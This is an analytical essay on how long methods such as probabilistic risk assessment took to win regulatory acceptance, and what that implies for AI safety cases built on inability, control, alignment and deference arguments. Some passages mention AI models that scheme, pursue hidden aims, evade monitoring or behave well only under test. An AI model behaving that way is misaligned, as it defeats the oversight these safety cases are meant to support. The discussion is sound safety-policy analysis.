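# How long new safety-assurance methods take to win regulatory acceptance, and what that suggests for AI alignment arguments

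## What counts as acceptance, and how to measure the time it takes

A safety regulator decides whether a nuclear reactor, airliner, drug or oil platform may go into service, largely on evidence that the builder or operator supplies. An assurance method is a way of producing evidence that a system is safe enough. Engineers and scientists occasionally propose new ones, such as calculating how likely an accident is, proving mathematically that software meets its specification, or using a blood measurement in place of survival in a drug trial. A new method is of little use to a company until a regulator accepts its results as evidence. In nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil, medicine and automated driving, that acceptance has sometimes come within about two years and sometimes taken more than twenty.

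Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are running into the same problem. So far they have mostly argued that their systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) found this argument implicit in the companies' safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and promise extra safeguards for any system that acquires them. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.) This argument stops working as the systems improve. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that some of the abilities the safety case rules out, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make the product better. The developer is therefore working to add abilities that would invalidate its safety argument.

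In cyber security, the expiry may already have arrived. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in order to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Such evidence concerns what a system would do rather than what it can do. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. How long might a regulator take to accept an argument of this new kind?

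### Safety cases and the arguments inside them

Ideally, the documentation OpenAI has in mind would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Under the older approach, a builder showed safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow the rules without thinking hard about what might go wrong. With a safety case, reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

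Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch what each might contain for an AI model. The objective could be to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument could be that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence could be test results and reports from hired attackers. The scope would describe who can use the model and how much it can later improve before the developer must write a new safety case.

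Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed only part of the idea of a safety case. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas much of the AI literature treats it as a justification the developer writes once the model is ready for release. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this complaint because it applies to training.

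A regulator may accept the format and still reject what a developer puts in it. British practice has long recognised safety cases, but that recognition doesn't commit any regulator to a particular claim about an AI model's behaviour. (The line blurs where a regulator has never dealt with safety cases before, because there the format is itself the new assurance method.)

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) supplied the classification of AI safety arguments that most later work uses. It illustrates the classification with four possible reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond: the robber is an infant, the robber is in jail, the robber simply does not steal, or the head of the security service vouches that the diamond is secure.

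The infant corresponds to an inability argument, the claim that an AI system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. For example, a model that fails even basic questions about growing a pathogen cannot guide a terrorist to a biological weapon. To build such an argument, testers list the ways the model or its users could cause the harm, then design harmless stand-in tasks that anyone following those routes would have to master. Developers train the model on demonstrations of the tasks, in case it has hidden abilities, and see whether it still fails. The testers will inevitably miss some routes, so the developer also needs a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues do not expect the argument to last, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

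Jail corresponds to a control argument, which is that the system could do harm if left alone, but monitoring and confinement would stop it. This argument still depends on the system's inability to evade those restraints.

An alignment argument is the claim that an AI system would not cause a given harm even where it could. For example, a coding agent could plant a hidden flaw in its developer's servers, but the developer has good evidence that it reliably follows its instructions. Clymer and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the term "alignment" in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses it too, and lists inability, control and alignment as the agreed hierarchy. The developer has to show that the system behaves well wherever people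 can reliably judge its behaviour, and then that it will continue to do so in use. The second is harder to show, because a system might behave well under test and misbehave once it has a real opportunity. The categories can also overlap in practice. According to a footnote in the 2025 debate sketch, its own argument might count as control, alignment or a mixture.

The last type is the deference argument, which claims that a system is safe because a trusted and capable AI adviser judges it to be so. For example, an adviser whose safety judgements have proved at least as good as those of human experts might examine a model too complex for people to assess and report that it is safe to release. Someone must first establish that the adviser is honest, which will usually require an alignment argument about the adviser. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then control,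 then trustworthiness, and on deference only when humans can no longer review the systems themselves.

### Who does the accepting

Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which a developer writes the safety case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it. For frontier AI, the decision-maker is still usually the company. A company that relies on its own safety case hasn't won acceptance in the sense used for reactors or drugs, where an outside authority can refuse approval.

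Few such authorities exist for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement and is not a regulator, so nothing guarantees action when its assessment differs from a company's. The White House accord that six American technology companies signed in September 2026 includes plans for outside auditors, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it does not create a certification process, name a supervising agency or specify what the auditors should test.

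The European Union has gone further by giving its AI Office the power, since 2 August 2026, to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that providers still partly define what compliance and safety mean, and do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. The AI Office is probably the closest thing to a body that could accept or reject an alignment argument, though it would judge partly by the companies' own criteria.

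### Five milestones and one lead time

Even with a regulator in place, acceptance rarely happens on a single day. Consider an invented method called "strain mapping", which uses sensor readings to estimate how likely a cable car's cable is to break. In 1980 its inventors publish a study of a complete working cable car. In 1984 the national inspectorate lets one operator postpone a cable replacement, partly on the basis of a strain map. Official guidance follows in 1992, an engineering society publishes a standard in 1997, and a 2005 rule requires every operator to submit a map.

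| Milestone | Definition | Strain mapping | Years since demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The first published application of a method to a real system at full scope | 1980 | 0 |
| First use | The first regulatory decision that relies in part on the method | 1984 | 4 |
| Recognition | The first rule, policy or official guidance saying that the method's results may count as evidence in general | 1992 | 12 |
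| Quality standard | An agreed document by which a reviewer can tell a good application of the method from a bad one | 1997 | 17 |
| Requirement | The point at which a regulator demands the method or makes it central to approval | 2005 | 25 |

One could defensibly say that strain mapping took four, twelve or twenty-five years to win acceptance, without getting any facts wrong. An optimist about AI could collect first uses from one industry, a pessimist could collect requirements from another, and the two could argue indefinitely while agreeing on every date.

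Lead time therefore means the years from demonstration to recognition, unless other milestones are named. For strain mapping, it is twelve years. Recognition is a better end point than first use, which may result from one sympathetic official and one unusual application. It is also better than requirement, since a regulator may be satisfied with a method and still see no reason to make everyone use it. But this choice is a convention, and it is wrong for some purposes, such as when a company wants a single approval and so cares about first use.

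Lead time starts with a demonstration that covers a real system at full scope, as the 1975 Reactor Safety Study did for American nuclear power. A proposal or a small trial does not count. The 2025 debate sketch does not count either, because its details are hypothetical and, Buhl and colleagues say, it cannot yet support a strong alignment argument. Lead time therefore excludes the research before a demonstration, which Clymer and colleagues allow might take decades for some safety arguments. The total wait for a usable alignment argument includes both periods.

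The milestones need not come in the table's order. An engineering society may publish a quality standard first, and the regulator may then recognise the method by citing it. A regulator may issue guidance inviting a kind of evidence that no applicant has yet submitted, which puts recognition before first use. After a bad accident, a government may require a method by law. Because the law also establishes that the results count, recognition and requirement fall on the same day, perhaps years before anyone has written down how to apply the method well. A regulator could also recognise a method before its first full demonstration, which would make the lead time negative.

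Researchers disagree about what a quality standard should look like. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators publish soft guidelines for assessing AI safety cases and turn them into hard standards where they can. Their example of a hard standard is an aviation requirement that a navigation system locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles at a specified reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist to let a developer fit the argument to the system, and that fixed rules would defeat this purpose. Both positions seem compatible with a document that sets out what reviewers should look for, which is all the milestone requires.

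### Acceptance and validity

Acceptance is what an authority does with a method's results, so none of these dates shows whether the method is valid, meaning that its results track real safety. The inspectorate might have recognised strain maps in 1992 even if they were worthless, because operators liked them and no cable had happened to break. Or the maps might have been excellent and still waited twelve years because the inspectorate employed nobody who could check the calculations. Buhl and colleagues' 2024 paper lists the capacity to review safety cases among the things that AI developers and regulators have yet to build. A short lead time is no achievement if the method is bad, and a long one may include years when critics found real faults and the inventors fixed them.

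Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for acceptance without validity, when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's warning that safety arguments often omit important threats and that the people assessing them may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern in his inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which concentrate on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read both side by side. Feakins and colleagues answer that the Ministry of Defence, among others, considered risk cases and rejected them. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way, so wide acceptance of the format is weak evidence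 that it works.

In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that a model pursuing hidden aims inside the company could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had some awareness of its own situation, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short. Outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research, so it is uncertain whether even the company accepted it.

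The reviewers challenged the validity of the premise about stealth, which rests on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cite a faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a bad code release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike crash exceeds it on British losses alone, which is enough to refute the claim as written. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been as harmless as the company believed, even though the company's argument did not establish this.

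## Probabilistic risk assessment in US nuclear regulation, 1975 to 2026

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a calculation of what can go wrong in a system, how likely each sequence of failures is and what it would cause. The first one to cover whole nuclear power plants appeared in the United States in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed PRA as general policy in 1995, and in March 2026 it completed an optional set of licensing rules that gives PRA a larger role than before. The NRC was using PRA in particular rules well before the 1995 policy, so the method won partial acceptance much sooner than these dates suggest.

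### Regulation by design-basis accident

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, licensed reactors without calculating how likely an accident was. Under its "deterministic" approach, a designer listed credible "design-basis accidents", such as the rupture of a large coolant pipe, and showed that the plant's safety systems would cope with each one. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), a history published by the NRC, a loss of outside electricity counted as credible, but a meteor strike did not.

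In a deterministic analysis, the designer makes pessimistic assumptions, calculates how hot the fuel would get in an accident or how much radiation would reach the site boundary, and compares the result with a limit. But the likelihood of the accident remains largely a matter of judgement, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) explains.

To allow for what they did not know, designers added layers of protection, a principle they called defence in depth. Radioactive material had to escape the fuel pellet, its metal cladding, the coolant system and the containment building before it could reach anyone outside, and even then distance and evacuation plans offered some protection. Important safety systems also had to keep working if any single component failed.

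These rules leave gaps. An accident that grows out of several minor faults may never appear on the list. The single-failure rule treats a component that often breaks the same as one that almost never does, and it offers little protection against a fault that disables both a component and its backup.

The larger reactors of the 1960s made it harder for regulators to ignore how likely accidents were. In 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that a melting core in one of these plants might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment building. Until then, regulators had counted on containment to hold the radioactivity in any accident. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) quotes Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as saying that the industry now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but extremely unlikely. There was no accepted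 method for showing that an accident was that unlikely.

### How a PRA works

A PRA begins with an initiating event, such as a small leak in a coolant pipe, and an estimate of how often it happens. The analyst then draws an event tree, which splits into a success branch and a failure branch at each safety system that should respond. Each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence. Some end with the reactor safely shut down and others with a damaged core.

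To find the probability of a failure branch, the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a whole system and works back to faults in its parts. Logic gates connect the two. Under an AND gate, the system fails only if all the faults below the gate occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the faults are independent. Under an OR gate, any one fault is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities. (Adding slightly overstates the answer, but the error is negligible when the numbers are small.)

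Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each pump fails once in 100 demands. The core loses cooling only if both pumps fail, so a fault tree joins the two failures with an AND gate. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing cooling is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps. Perhaps the same technician maintained them both badly. This shared fault occurs once in 1,000 demands. The remaining failures still have to coincide by chance, which adds less than 1 in 10,000:

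(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

Both pumps therefore fail together about once in 1,000 demands, roughly ten times as often as first calculated. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable it too. An analyst who assumed independence would nevertheless put the chance of all three failing at one in a million.

Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event makes several components fail. In March 1975 a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety.

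The analyst then multiplies the probability that the pumps fail by the frequency of the initiating event. If a leak that needs the pumps happens once in 100 years of operation, this sequence damages the core about once in 100,000 years, or once in a million years if the pumps are assumed to fail independently. A Level 1 PRA adds up the frequencies of all such sequences to get the core damage frequency, which is the output regulators use most. A Level 2 PRA also estimates how often containment would fail and what it would release, and a Level 3 PRA adds an estimate of the harm to health and property.

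The arithmetic is easier than finding realistic failure rates, including rates for very rare failures, and identifying every accident sequence that matters. The total risk estimate leaves out any sequence that nobody thought of, however dangerous it is.

### Early failures, 1953 to 1969

The first attempt came from Hanford, in Washington State, where the AEC's reactors made plutonium for nuclear weapons. An AEC advisory committee wanted to keep the public away from each reactor by a distance in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a 250-megawatt reactor, this meant five miles. Hanford was large, but still too small to satisfy the formula for all its reactors, so the committee pressed General Electric (GE), which ran the site, to give another reason to believe they were safe.

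In 1953 GE's head of statistics at Hanford proposed to examine each link in the chain of events leading to a disaster and combine the results. The company gave up on realistic estimates after eight months. Its staff could not imagine every route to failure, and their failure records did not suit the statistical method. Bartel adds that the statisticians did not know reactors and the engineers did not know statistics. GE kept collecting component data, but in 1964 it admitted it still had no working model.

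Meanwhile, the AEC had calculated the consequences of an accident but not its probability. Its 1957 report, WASH-740, estimated that a worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, though some refused to give a number. Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update in 1964, hoping that newer safety systems would lower the estimated damage. But reactors had grown, and the new worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths.

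The AEC tried to make this result less alarming by estimating the probability of a major accident. One estimate relied on the short operating record of real reactors and could show only that an accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could have two accidents a year. Another estimate relied more on judgement and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC's regulatory staff judged both estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the 1965 update.

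A dispute that began in 1969 shows how much common-cause failures mattered. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, worried about an "anticipated transient without scram", a routine disturbance followed by failure of the emergency shutdown system. GE put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, but Stephen Hanauer, a leading technical adviser at the AEC, dismissed its figures as "fake probabilities". The AEC's staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 demands, and Epler pointed out that one manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

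### The Reactor Safety Study, 1972 to 1975

The AEC tried again largely because of politics. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update, and the agency refused but promised a new study. At first it planned to use a few staff and about $200,000. By 1972 the AEC had lost an important environmental court case and was fighting critics over whether emergency cooling systems would work, so it wanted a much more ambitious study.

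In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the study. Hanauer himself had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen led the work part-time, alongside Saul Levine of the AEC. Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, which took three years and cost about $3 million. Bell Labs had invented fault trees for missiles in 1962, and Rasmussen's team combined them with event trees to follow accidents through an entire plant. They studied two reactors of different designs, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

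Rasmussen won final approval from the commissioners in May 1973 with a rough estimate that a serious core-melt accident had a probability of one in a million. After more detailed work, the team's draft of August 1974 instead put the probability of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, or about one melt every 170 years with 100 reactors. But the team expected most melts to do far less harm than WASH-740 had suggested, because containment would usually limit the release.

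The study also found, unexpectedly, that large pipe ruptures, which designers had treated as the ultimate test of a plant, contributed less to the danger than small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. Wellock considers this the study's lasting achievement. The AEC had commissioned the study as a public relations tool to confirm its beliefs about safety, but the results showed that some of those beliefs were wrong.

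The study still contained public relations material, mostly in the executive summary. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, had asked for a comparison of nuclear and everyday risks, and the summary included graphs that showed reactor risks alongside those of air crashes and earthquakes. When the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, presented the first results to Congress, she compared a major accident to drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Rasmussen's estimates were very uncertain, unlike poker odds, which are known exactly. By the time the final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975, the newly created NRC had inherited the study and the argument over it.

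### The Lewis review and the Commission's retreat

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing the NRC, told the agency that many people thought the report had given a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts to review it under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Their report, published in September 1978, endorsed the method but criticized the numbers. They found that the study had made the analysis of reactor safety more rational and had traced the course of many possible accidents. They praised fault trees and supported the use of PRA in regulation. But they found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, because the data were sparse, the statistics were sometimes faulty and nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures. They also found that the study had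 handled earthquakes, fires and human error poorly, had considered only reactors running at full power, and had made optimistic assumptions about evacuation. They particularly criticized the executive summary for hiding most of the uncertainty from readers.

In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, called the study's peer review inadequate and warned staff against using absolute risk figures uncritically. It did not reject PRA itself, and it acknowledged that the study offered important insights. The press gave that part less attention, and the *New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study.

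The staff seem to have taken much the same message. Wellock's short NRC history, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes Tom Murley, who later ran the agency's reactor office, on the decision's "chilling effect on the staff". A careful official could have read the Lewis report as permission to use PRA for some purposes, but few would have wanted to be the first to do so after a public humiliation.

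### Three Mile Island and the first uses in rules

On 28 March 1979, two months after the Commission's statement, a cooling pump stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve then opened as it should but failed to close, letting coolant escape while the control panel seemed to show that it had shut. The operators misunderstood what was happening and turned off pumps they needed. Part of the core melted, but containment held most of the radioactivity and people outside received no significant dose.

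The accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which WASH-1400 had ranked high as risks. The study had not predicted the accident, however. Its Surry analysis contained no sequence in which operators switched off the pumps because they had misread an instrument, and Three Mile Island had a different reactor design. The accident is good evidence that the study had identified the right kinds of danger. It provides very little evidence on whether one in 17,000 was the right number, since a single melt is compatible with a wide range of frequencies.

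Two official inquiries, one appointed by President Carter and one by the NRC, recommended wider use of risk assessment. The NRC's inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, complained that the agency had been slow to apply the techniques even though they had improved since 1975. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was describing PRA as important to licensing reviews and regulatory requirements.

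PRA then helped to settle two old disputes. In 1984 the NRC issued a rule on anticipated transients without scram, which required operators to install equipment that works independently of the ordinary shutdown system. In 1988 it issued a rule on station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, which WASH-1400 had identified as an important danger 13 years earlier. *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the NRC's later general policy on PRA, says PRA played an effective part in both rulemakings.

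Before Three Mile Island, licensing used probabilities only in special areas, such as estimating the chance that an aircraft or a tornado would hit a proposed site. These calculations did not model a whole plant, so they hardly count as uses of PRA.

The NRC adopted safety goals in August 1986, after a trial version in 1983. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death or of dying from cancer. Checking whether a plant meets them requires something like a PRA. But the Commission remained cautious about PRA results, and in 1990 it told its staff to apply the goals to industry-wide rules, not to licensing decisions about particular plants.

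PRA then spread to every operating reactor. In November 1988 the NRC asked operators to examine each plant for vulnerabilities to severe accidents. It strongly encouraged them to use a PRA but accepted other methods. In December 1990 it published NUREG-1150, a new assessment of five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. Using 15 more years of data and better techniques, the analysts estimated the chance of a core melt at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per plant per year, a range that includes the earlier estimate.

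### General policy and numerical thresholds

By 1991 NRC staff were using PRA often enough to worry the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's panel of independent experts. The committee thought PRA was valuable but complained that staff treated uncertainty inconsistently from case to case. In 1993 an internal working group concluded that the agency needed better guidance, training, methods and data.

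In the resulting policy statement of 16 August 1995, the NRC declared that the "use of PRA technology should be increased in all regulatory matters", as far as methods and data allowed, and in a way that complemented deterministic analysis and defence in depth. Twelve of the 17 letters it received about the draft explicitly supported the basic idea, and the rest suggested changes without opposing it. The policy did not require operators to perform a PRA, but with it the NRC told both staff and industry that PRA results could count in regulatory decisions, which is the milestone of recognition.

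It did not specify how much PRA results should count, and one commenter complained about the absence of decision criteria. Regulatory Guide 1.174 supplied some criteria in 1998 for operators that want to change the terms of a plant's licence. It sets thresholds for increases in core damage frequency, and thresholds ten times stricter for increases in the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity, which might reach people before they could evacuate.

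| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the proposed change |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Very small: the NRC will generally consider it |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Small: the NRC will consider it if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally consider it |

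To get a change approved, the operator must preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins and monitor the change's effects, in addition to showing a favourable risk estimate.

The pump example shows that the NRC's response to a request can depend on how the analyst models shared causes. Suppose an operator asks to test its two pumps half as often, and this doubles each pump's chance of failure to 1 in 50. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the core damage frequency rises by about 12 in a million per year, which is above the upper limit. An analyst who ignored shared causes would calculate a rise of only 3 in a million, which is low enough for the NRC to consider the request.

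Because so much depended on the modelling, reviewers needed a way to judge a PRA's quality. During the 1995 consultation, one commenter urged the NRC to require rigorous standards, while another feared that detailed standards would make the models too rigid. The NRC replied that it would demand quality in proportion to the PRA's use, and admitted that the plant examinations of 1988 did not provide a complete basis for regulatory decisions. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a PRA standard in 2002. In 2004 the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200, which relied partly on that standard, explained how an operator could show that its PRA was technically adequate. The numerical thresholds were therefore in use for about four years before there was an agreed way to judge the calculations behind them.

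### The dispute over the numbers

Critics of PRA have a good case against its absolute figures. During the argument over failed shutdowns, AEC staff began to discuss a goal of a one-in-10-million chance per year for any single type of accident. Confirming that a plant met it would take generations of operating experience. In 1984 the NRC's own PRA reference document, NUREG-1050, conceded that severe accidents were too rare for anyone to validate the estimates directly. It put the uncertainty in core-melt frequency at about a factor of ten for accidents that start inside the plant, not counting errors in the model. For earthquakes, fires and floods, the true value might be 10 to 30 times higher or lower than the estimate.

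Completeness is a more awkward problem, since a calculation can't show which failures the analyst forgot to include. In the 1960s Hanauer doubted that analysts had considered every way a reactor could fail, and the missing operator error at Surry partly supports his doubt. Analysts using PRA have also struggled to account for bad management and for people who do the wrong thing, rather than fail to do the right one. The NRC acknowledged in 1995 that methods for both were still immature.

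In a briefing in early 1979, Harold Lewis told the Commission that the uncertainties in WASH-1400 were so large that he could learn nothing useful about civilian reactors from it. This was harsher than his committee's report, which had praised the study's insights, but the two views are compatible if the criticism applies to the overall risk figure and the praise to the discovery that small leaks matter.

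The NRC replied in its 1995 policy that uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which affects every method of regulation. Deterministic rules deal with this by adding what engineers hope is enough caution. A PRA makes some of the unknowns explicit, so staff can examine which ones matter most. The agency would also keep its deterministic rules and defence in depth, so a plant would still have other protection if its PRA were wrong.

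This reply seems right, but it only justifies using PRA to compare dangers and find weak points. PRA's record in those uses is fairly good. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis committee who later directed the NRC's research, said in 2015 that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". But he was hardly neutral by then, and NUREG-1150's close agreement with WASH-1400 is only modest support, because the two studies shared a method and could have made the same mistakes.

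The reply is a much weaker reason to trust an absolute figure. Regulatory Guide 1.174 partly avoids this problem by focusing on changes in risk, since an error that affects the plant equally before and after a change may largely cancel out. But as the pumps show, the error from a badly modelled common cause does not cancel. The guide also still requires an estimate of total core damage frequency when a change falls in its middle band.

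### What Parts 52 and 53 require

In 1989, the NRC added Part 52 to its regulations, which lets a company have a standard reactor design certified before anyone decides where to build it. The original rule required the application to include a PRA of the design, so PRA was compulsory for these applicants six years before the NRC had a general policy on using it.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for advanced reactors, says in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) that risk measures had long informed decisions "but not as a formal regulatory requirement". This is consistent with the PRA requirement in Part 52. Applicants had to submit a PRA, but approval rested mainly on deterministic rules and did not depend on meeting a fixed risk limit.

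Part 53 gives risk analysis a larger role. Congress ordered a new framework in 2019 because the existing rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to request repeated exemptions. The Commission affirmed the final rule on 25 March 2026 and published it on 30 March. The rule took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Developers may still choose the older licensing routes.

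K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm publication, calls PRA "central" to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning under the new Part 53 rules. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* calls for "A PRA, other SREs [systematic risk evaluations], or a combination thereof". An applicant could therefore in principle get a licence under Part 53 without a PRA, whereas a design applicant needs one under Part 52, the supposedly more traditional route.

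Part 53 does require that some such analysis shape the design. The applicant must use it to help choose which accidents to plan for, to decide which equipment matters most to safety, and to judge whether defence in depth is adequate. The operator must then update it at least every five years and upgrade it using methods that the NRC finds acceptable. The NRC left the single-failure rule out of Part 53 on the grounds that it ignores how much a component contributes to risk. But the applicant must still analyse design-basis accidents "using deterministic methods". Fifty-one years after WASH-1400, even the NRC's most risk-based rules for reactors keep part of the approach that PRA was meant to supplement.

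### Did PRA take decades?

| Milestone | Event | Year | Years since demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Final Reactor Safety Study | 1975 | 0 |
| First use | Rule on transients without scram | 1984 | 9 |
| Requirement, new standard designs | Part 52 | 1989 | 14 |
| Recognition | PRA policy statement | 1995 | 20 |
| Quality standard | Mechanical engineers' PRA standard | 2002 | 27 |
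| Central role, but with alternatives to PRA | Part 53 | 2026 | 51 |

PRA took 20 years to go from demonstration to recognition. Its first use came nine years after demonstration, or more likely sooner. Palladino's remarks in 1982 suggest that PRA was already influencing individual licensing reviews, though he didn't name a particular decision.

The date of recognition is also debatable. The 1995 statement was the first to cover regulatory matters in general, so 20 years is the more natural figure for the lead time. The figure falls to ten years if acceptance is dated from the NRC's 1985 policy on severe accidents, which treated PRAs as an important source of information about existing plants and credited them with exposing weaknesses that operators could fix cheaply. The Commission's statement of January 1979 could technically qualify because it allowed that PRA offered useful insights,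 but it is a poor choice because it frightened staff away from the method.

Critics' objections explain some of the delay. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors, with poor data on human error and common-cause failures, and researchers spent much of the next 15 years fixing these faults. Three Mile Island prompted or hastened new research on fires, earthquakes and human reliability, and a German team applied similar methods to a German reactor at Biblis. The method was therefore better when the NRC endorsed PRA in general than when Lewis reviewed it. If NUREG-1150 counts as the first demonstration of this improved version, the NRC's endorsement took only about five years.

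Other delays had little to do with the quality of the method. In its 1995 policy, the NRC acknowledged that it had too few staff with the right expertise and that its offices applied PRA inconsistently. Existing rules were also based on decades of deterministic practice, which the NRC says in its account of the transition it could not quickly replace. The agency was still issuing new implementation plans in 2000 and 2007. In 2012 an NRC report proposed a formal risk-management framework for the whole agency, but the Commission had taken no policy action on the proposal when Bartel wrote in 2016.

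## Software assurance in aviation: process rules and mathematical proof

A nuclear analyst can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of similar pumps, but this method does not work for a new flight-control program. The program has no flight record, and software does not wear out. It fails only when its inputs trigger a mistake that has been there from the start.

Aviation regulators accepted one way around this problem quickly and another slowly. Since 1982 they have accepted evidence that a company developed and checked its software carefully. Mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements dates from the 1960s, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not recognise it for general use until 2013.

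### A limit of one in a billion

FAA rules require a "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be extremely improbable. In its guidance, the agency interprets this as about one occurrence in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives two explanations for the origin of this number.

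The first starts with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes. If none of them is to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each must happen less than once in a billion hours (100 × 10 million).

The second calculation uses the accident record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate equally among the same 100 possible catastrophes again gives one per billion hours for each.

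Both calculations are rough, and modern fleets are much larger. But the limit is not absurdly strict. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a system that barely met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

### What testing can show

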